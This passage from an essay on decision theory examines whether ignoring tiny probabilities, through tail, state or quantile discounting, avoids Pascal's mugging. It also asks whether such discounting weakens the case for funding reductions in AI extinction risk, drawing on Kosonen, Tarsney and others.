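One way to avoid paying is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it unless something unexpected happens. You would plan to decline both offers and then do so. Kosonen rejects this because, if you do face the coin toss, the plan requires you to accept an even chance of losing $1,000,000 for the sake of a dollar, when you could walk away for free. If the chance of facing B is 1.01% instead of 2%, B could have a 99% chance of the loss and the package with B would still be better. A resolute person will say that a good plan can justify otherwise foolish choices, but Kosonen thinks this one is still unreasonable.

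The problem arises even without a dealer. Suppose you could commit now, for free, to choosing B over A if the choice arises. Under tail discounting, you should do so, even though you could wait to find out whether you face the choice before deciding. Kosonen concedes that calling this irrational might beg the question, since it may just amount to saying that you shouldn't prefer the package with B. But that preference is hard to defend in its own right, because the loss can be as large as you like. Fanatics are open to money pumps too, but the known ones use gambles with infinitely many outcomes, whereas this one needs only three outcomes and two decisions.

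### Could it still be a useful rule of thumb?

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends discounting as a more reasonable heuristic than expected value theory, on the grounds that a rule of thumb can be useful even if it fails in contrived cases. The author accepts that discounting needs adjusting for repeated risks. If the risk of dying on a one-mile drive is below your threshold, you would never wear a seatbelt, however many miles you drove. The author suggests assessing such decisions together.

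However, it is unclear which decisions belong together. In the discussion below the essay, one reader imagines 8 billion people who can each either accept a trivial inconvenience or run a one-in-a-million risk of something awful. If everyone's threshold for ignoring risks is just above one in a million, everyone takes the risk, and about 8,000 people suffer the awful outcome. Everyone agrees that this is worse than 8 billion trivial inconveniences. The author is inclined to say that all of them acted rationally and the 8,000 were unlucky. But this is a poor result if we judge a rule of thumb by how well things go when people use it.

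Schwitzgebel (2024) takes a more radical view in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*. He compares decision theory to theories in physics that work well in their own domains but that nobody has managed to combine. He thinks decision theory breaks down below some vague level of probability, where we can reasonably ignore it. Because he doesn't propose a precise threshold with the usual calculations above it, he doesn't have to defend tail discounting's verdicts near such a threshold.

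Richard Chappell objects in the comments that rejecting formal theories does not remove the paradox. Anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers, he says, will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they have a theory. Schwitzgebel answers that it is reasonable not to commit in advance, and that there may be no single best response. That seems fair as a comment on how much we know, but it supports doing without a general rule rather than adopting tail discounting.

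Another defence is that our evidence about very small probabilities is poor. Hayley Clatterbuck makes this argument in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, which accompanies a tool for donors that uses tail discounting. Clatterbuck distinguishes known chances, such as those of a fair coin, from probabilities that express our uncertainty about what the world is like, such as the chance that a mugger has magic powers. Our evidence has limited precision. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Clatterbuck argues that if we can't tell a one-in-a-billion chance from zero, we may sometimes treat it as zero.

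This gives the threshold a basis other than intuition. It also explains why we shouldn't be troubled by pairs of prospects whose probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent, since in practice we could never tell them apart. But it doesn't help when we know the exact probabilities, as we do in the devil's deals and Kosonen's gambles. It also doesn't show that we should round down to zero. If all we know is that a probability lies between zero and one in a billion, we could just as well use the middle of the range, and a large enough payoff would then dominate the decision again.

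Clatterbuck finds one case especially difficult. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and you can pay for a missile whose chance of stopping it is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rounding that chance down to zero means not buying the missile, which seems reckless. Clatterbuck's best answer is that wasting the money would be a much smaller mistake than giving up a real chance of survival, so you should act on one of the higher probabilities in the range. Rounding down is easier to justify when both options carry improbable dangers, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer another asteroid towards Earth. On this view, whether you may ignore a small probability depends partly on the stakes. Tail discounting uses the same threshold whatever the stakes, so this defence supports a more flexible rule.

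## Does tail discounting weaken the case for reducing extinction risk from AI?

The argument for prioritising extinction risk multiplies a small change in probability by a huge number of future lives. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Bostrom supposes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct and considers reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential) by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. On his figures, this would be worth 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, though he gives a lower figure of 10²⁰.

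Tail discounting defeats Pascal's mugger, but for the most part it doesn't defeat the argument for reducing extinction risk from AI, because that argument relies on a tiny change in a probability that may itself be quite large.

### Tiny probabilities and tiny changes

Pascal has almost no chance of winning 1,000 quadrillion happy days, whether or not he pays. Tarsney points out that most real choices are different. If you don't vote, your candidate might still have a 50% chance of winning, which your vote would raise very slightly. Likewise, humanity might survive or go extinct whether or not you donate.

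Suppose extinction is worth 0, survival is worth 1,000,000, and the threshold is 0.001. You can either cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points or add 1 unit of value whatever happens. The options have these values:

| | Do nothing | Cut the risk | Sure gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, no discounting | 900,000 | 900,010 | 900,001 |
| 10% risk, tail discounting | 900,802 | 900,812 | 900,803 |
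| 0.05% risk, no discounting | 999,500 | 999,510 | 999,501 |
| 0.05% risk, tail discounting | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |

If the risk is 10%, the cut is worth about 10 units with or without discounting, so it beats the sure gain. Discounting the bottom tail removes 0.1 percentage points from the chance of extinction whether or not you cut the risk. That leaves 9.9% if you do nothing and 9.899% if you cut the risk, so the full cut of 0.001 percentage points still counts.

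If the risk is only 0.05%, all of it falls in the bottom tail, and you would ignore the cut except to break ties. You would even choose a sure gain of 1 unit over eliminating the risk, which is worth 500 units in ordinary expected value.

Under tail discounting, how large the overall risk is matters much more than the size of your contribution. Bostrom's argument still works for a similar reason. With a threshold of 0.001, most of a 1% chance of 10⁵² lives lies outside the top tail, so a tiny increase in that chance counts in full. Tarsney concludes that when the risk of extinction is around 50%, tail discounting is just as fanatical about tiny reductions as ordinary expected value theory.

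### Is the risk large enough?

Longtermism is the view that what matters most about our acts now is their effect on the far future. Kosonen defends it against three objections based on ignoring small probabilities, in her thesis and in a later working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). One objection is that existential catastrophes are too improbable to consider.

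For AI, the estimates differ about a hundredfold. At the high end, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of extinction risk above 10% within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported this in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Kosonen's figures are older:

- In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at 1 in 10.
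- In a survey published in 2018, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would eventually have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.
- In 2021 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used 0.1% for a catastrophe within 100 years at least as bad as extinction, which they intended as a very conservative figure.

These estimates cover different periods and outcomes, and all are judgements rather than measurements. But with a threshold of 0.001, a risk of 5% or 10% clearly counts. A risk of 0.1% would just fit inside the bottom tail if nothing else could cause extinction and no outcome could be worse than extinction.

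Neither condition is likely to hold. Extinction is about equally bad whatever causes it, so the different causes are close together in the ranking and their probabilities add up. Kosonen puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid in the next century at 1 in 15 billion. If AI makes the total risk of extinction too large to discount, a tail discounter can't ignore the asteroid risk just because its own probability is tiny.

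Kosonen also argues that some futures may be worse than extinction because they contain so much human and animal suffering. If such futures have a 1% chance, they fill the bottom tail, and even a 0.05% risk of extinction counts in full. Oddly, this means you take a small risk of extinction seriously if you fear that the future may be terrible, but ignore it if you are confident that survivors would flourish. Kosonen acknowledges that some people will see this as a reason to reject tail discounting, since they wanted a rule that ignores improbable catastrophes.

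### Is the future large enough?

Another objection is that the future may contain too few people to matter so much once we ignore improbable scenarios. Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's estimate depend on space settlement and digital minds, which a sceptic might place in the top tail. Kosonen therefore asks how many future people there must be for $10,000 to do more good when spent on reducing extinction risk than on malaria bednets. She assumes that the bednets would save 2.5 lives, based on a 2020 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell of a little over $4,000 per life saved.

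For AI, she follows Greaves and MacAskill in assuming that $1 billion spent on safety would remove at least 1% of a 0.1% risk. A $10,000 share of that spending reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion, so it takes 25 billion future people to match the bednets. Her results for AI and two other risks are:

| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in risk over 100 years | Future people needed | Expected survival needed |
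|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The last column assumes a constant population of 11 billion, with everyone living 80 years. If humanity survives for another 87,000 years, a cautious estimate based on natural risks alone, there will be about 12 trillion more people. That is more than enough to justify AI safety, but too few to justify the other two. If humanity survives for a million years, roughly the average for species closely related to us, there will be about 140 trillion more people, which is enough to justify pandemic prevention too.

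An expected survival of 265 years requires an extinction risk of at most 0.38% a year. Ord's 2020 estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century amounts to about 0.18% a year. At a risk of 0.38% a year, the first 2,000 years contribute 264 of the 265 expected years, so the calculation also doesn't rely on a small chance of surviving for a very long time.

Nobody has measured the effect of the $1 billion, so it is the weakest figure. If the money is a thousand times less effective, AI safety beats the bednets only if there will be at least 25 trillion future people, which means about 180,000 years of survival. But if the risk is 10% and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, $10,000 saves an expected 80 of the 8 billion people alive today, which beats the bednets even if we ignore future generations. As Kosonen notes, reducing existential risk could be the right choice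 even if longtermism were false.

A high risk of extinction can also weaken the longtermist argument, because the future will probably be short if the risk stays high. In a simple model Kosonen discusses, the risk is the same every century. However high it is, removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of the lives in one century, which total about 14 billion on her assumptions. David Thorstad argues on this basis that pessimism about existential risk doesn't make reducing it overwhelmingly important, unless the danger will fall sharply after the next few centuries. Still, if AI were the only risk, a $10,000 donation that removed a ten-millionth of this century's risk would be worth more than 1,000 lives in this model.

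Tarsney (2023) examines how far we can predictably affect the distant future, and finds that the case for longtermism looks robust if we are willing to rely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. A tail discounter is not, so they need the larger futures to be reasonably likely. Kosonen thinks they are, because we know of no physical reason why space settlement or digital minds should be impossible, and it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen. With a discounting threshold of 0.001, the combined chance of these developments only has to exceed 0.1%.

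### Can one donor's contribution count?

In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says the strongest of the objections is that one person is very unlikely to make a difference. Tail discounting doesn't support this objection because it looks at how things turn out overall. State discounting, which ignores improbable states of the world, does support it if you divide the possible states like this:

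- AI causes a catastrophe whatever you do.
- AI causes a catastrophe unless you donate.
- AI causes no catastrophe whatever you do.

A $10,000 donation to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction. If you ignore that chance, donating is no better than doing nothing, and the money is better spent on bednets. You would ignore it under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but not under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion.

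It also depends on how you divide the states. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, some worse than others. If you treat each as a separate state, you might ignore them all even when you are very likely to make a difference. Another problem arises if you divide the states afresh for each pair of options. Kosonen supposes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the threshold is 2%, and you have three options:

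- Bednets save two lives and leave the risk at 5%.
- A pure AI safety project saves no lives now but cuts the risk to 3%.
- A mixed project saves one life now and cuts the risk to 4%.

You prefer the pure project to the bednets because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. You prefer the bednets to the mixed project because you ignore a difference of one point, and saving two lives is better than saving one. But you prefer the mixed project to the pure one for the same reason, so your preferences form a cycle.

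You can avoid this circle by considering all three options together when you divide the states, and you would then choose the bednets. But if the mixed project were unavailable, you would choose the pure project over the bednets. Adding another way to reduce the risk can therefore lead you to choose the bednets instead of reducing the risk.

A baseline version of tail discounting also supports the objection, because a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a vast difference lies wholly in the top tail of the differences you might make. A drawback of this version is that it conflicts with stochastic dominance.

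### Why ignoring small changes leads to cycles

Tarsney describes a more direct way to ignore small changes, which he calls quantile discounting. You rank each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare the two options at each point in the ranking. You choose an option if it is better over a large enough part of the ranking and worse over a part no larger than the threshold, no matter how much worse it is there.

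In the example with a 10% risk of extinction, the sure gain is 1 unit better than the risk reduction at almost every quantile. It is worse only between the 9.999% and 10% quantiles, where it results in extinction and the risk reduction results in survival. With a threshold of 0.001, quantile discounting gives no weight to that difference and ranks the sure gain higher.

The trouble is that small changes add up. Consider four options and three equally likely states:

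| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.4, which is absurdly high but keeps the example short. Each step from A to D improves two states by 1 and makes the other worse by 3. Quantile discounting ignores the loss because it affects only a third of the ranking, so B is better than A, C is better than B, and D is better than C. But D is worse than A in every state, so A is better than D.

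With a threshold of 0.001, the same construction needs 1,000 states and 1,000 steps. At each step, a society could accept a 0.1 percentage point rise in extinction risk in return for a small benefit, and consider this an improvement, until extinction was certain.

Tarsney proves that this problem is general. Suppose you think some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, no matter how much better that outcome is. You must then accept cycles, or deny either that every possible outcome could be improved or that getting a better outcome for certain is better than getting a worse one for certain. Both principles are very hard to deny. Tarsney concedes that the cycles may be extremely long. If you ignore only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, the shortest cycle has about 10¹⁵ steps, which makes it hard for anyone to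 exploit you. But he still considers cycles a serious drawback.

Tail discounting avoids cycles because it gives each option a single score. With a threshold of 0.4, only the middle fifth of each ranking counts, so A, B, C and D score 4, 5, 2 and 3. Moving from A to B is therefore an improvement, but moving from B to C is not, because the loss now falls in the middle fifth. Under the baseline version, every step is an improvement if each new choice becomes the status quo, because the middle fifth of the changes is always a gain of 1.

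Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* presents a similar choice. He argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of ordinary expected value theory or leads to cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid this problem. Tail discounting gives the fanatical verdicts, which is why it leaves most of the argument for reducing extinction risk intact.

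### Judging what a group can achieve

Kosonen has another reply to the objection about individual donors. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defence systems. Each has only a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance and doesn't try, to avoid a small sacrifice, the asteroid hits.

In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) similarly warns that views that undermine the case for the usual longtermist projects also tend to undermine the case for voting, wearing a seatbelt and building safer nuclear reactors. Kosonen proposes that we pool chances across people and ask whether everyone's efforts together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests similar pooling across one person's car journeys.

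On her figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. She considers this non-negligible, but it is below Buffon's threshold and well below 0.001. If the risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, the same spending would reduce it by 1 in 1,000, so this reply is more convincing if the high estimates are right.

It is also unclear why the group's chances should matter to you. A utilitarian who judges each act by its own consequences can't choose what everyone else does. Kosonen mentions several possible justifications, including rule consequentialism, which tells us to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Another is evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence of what others will choose, but this justification works only if they are similar enough to you.

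Even if we accept the proposal, we have to decide who belongs to the group and estimate what choices they face. We also need to know whether their chances are independent. If a googolplex of people pay Pascal's mugger, it is still very unlikely that any of them will be rewarded, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. Attempts to make AI safe could similarly fail together if they all rely on the same mistaken idea.

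Kosonen argues that longtermism is safe even if her proposal fails, because a rule that lets the asteroid hit is not credible. This is a good reason to doubt state discounting, although someone who has already accepted its cycles might accept this result too.

### Leaving some options unranked

Tarsney favors allowing incomplete preferences. You may have no preference between a sure benefit and a small reduction in the risk of extinction, without considering them equally good. Once you choose one, your later choices have to be consistent with its being at least as good as the other.

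If you begin with A in the three-state example and your only preference is for A over D, you may exchange A for B, and then B for C. You now treat C as at least as good as A, and you prefer A to D, so you refuse to exchange C for D. This lets you favour sure benefits for a long time without ending up worse off in every state.

Tarsney grants that carrying this policy as far as consistency allows might be unreasonable, but he doesn't think it is clearly irrational. His view permits a donor to choose either bednets or AI safety, at least until earlier choices commit the donor to one of them. So it removes the obligation to put extinction risk first, but gives no reason to think that doing so is a mistake.
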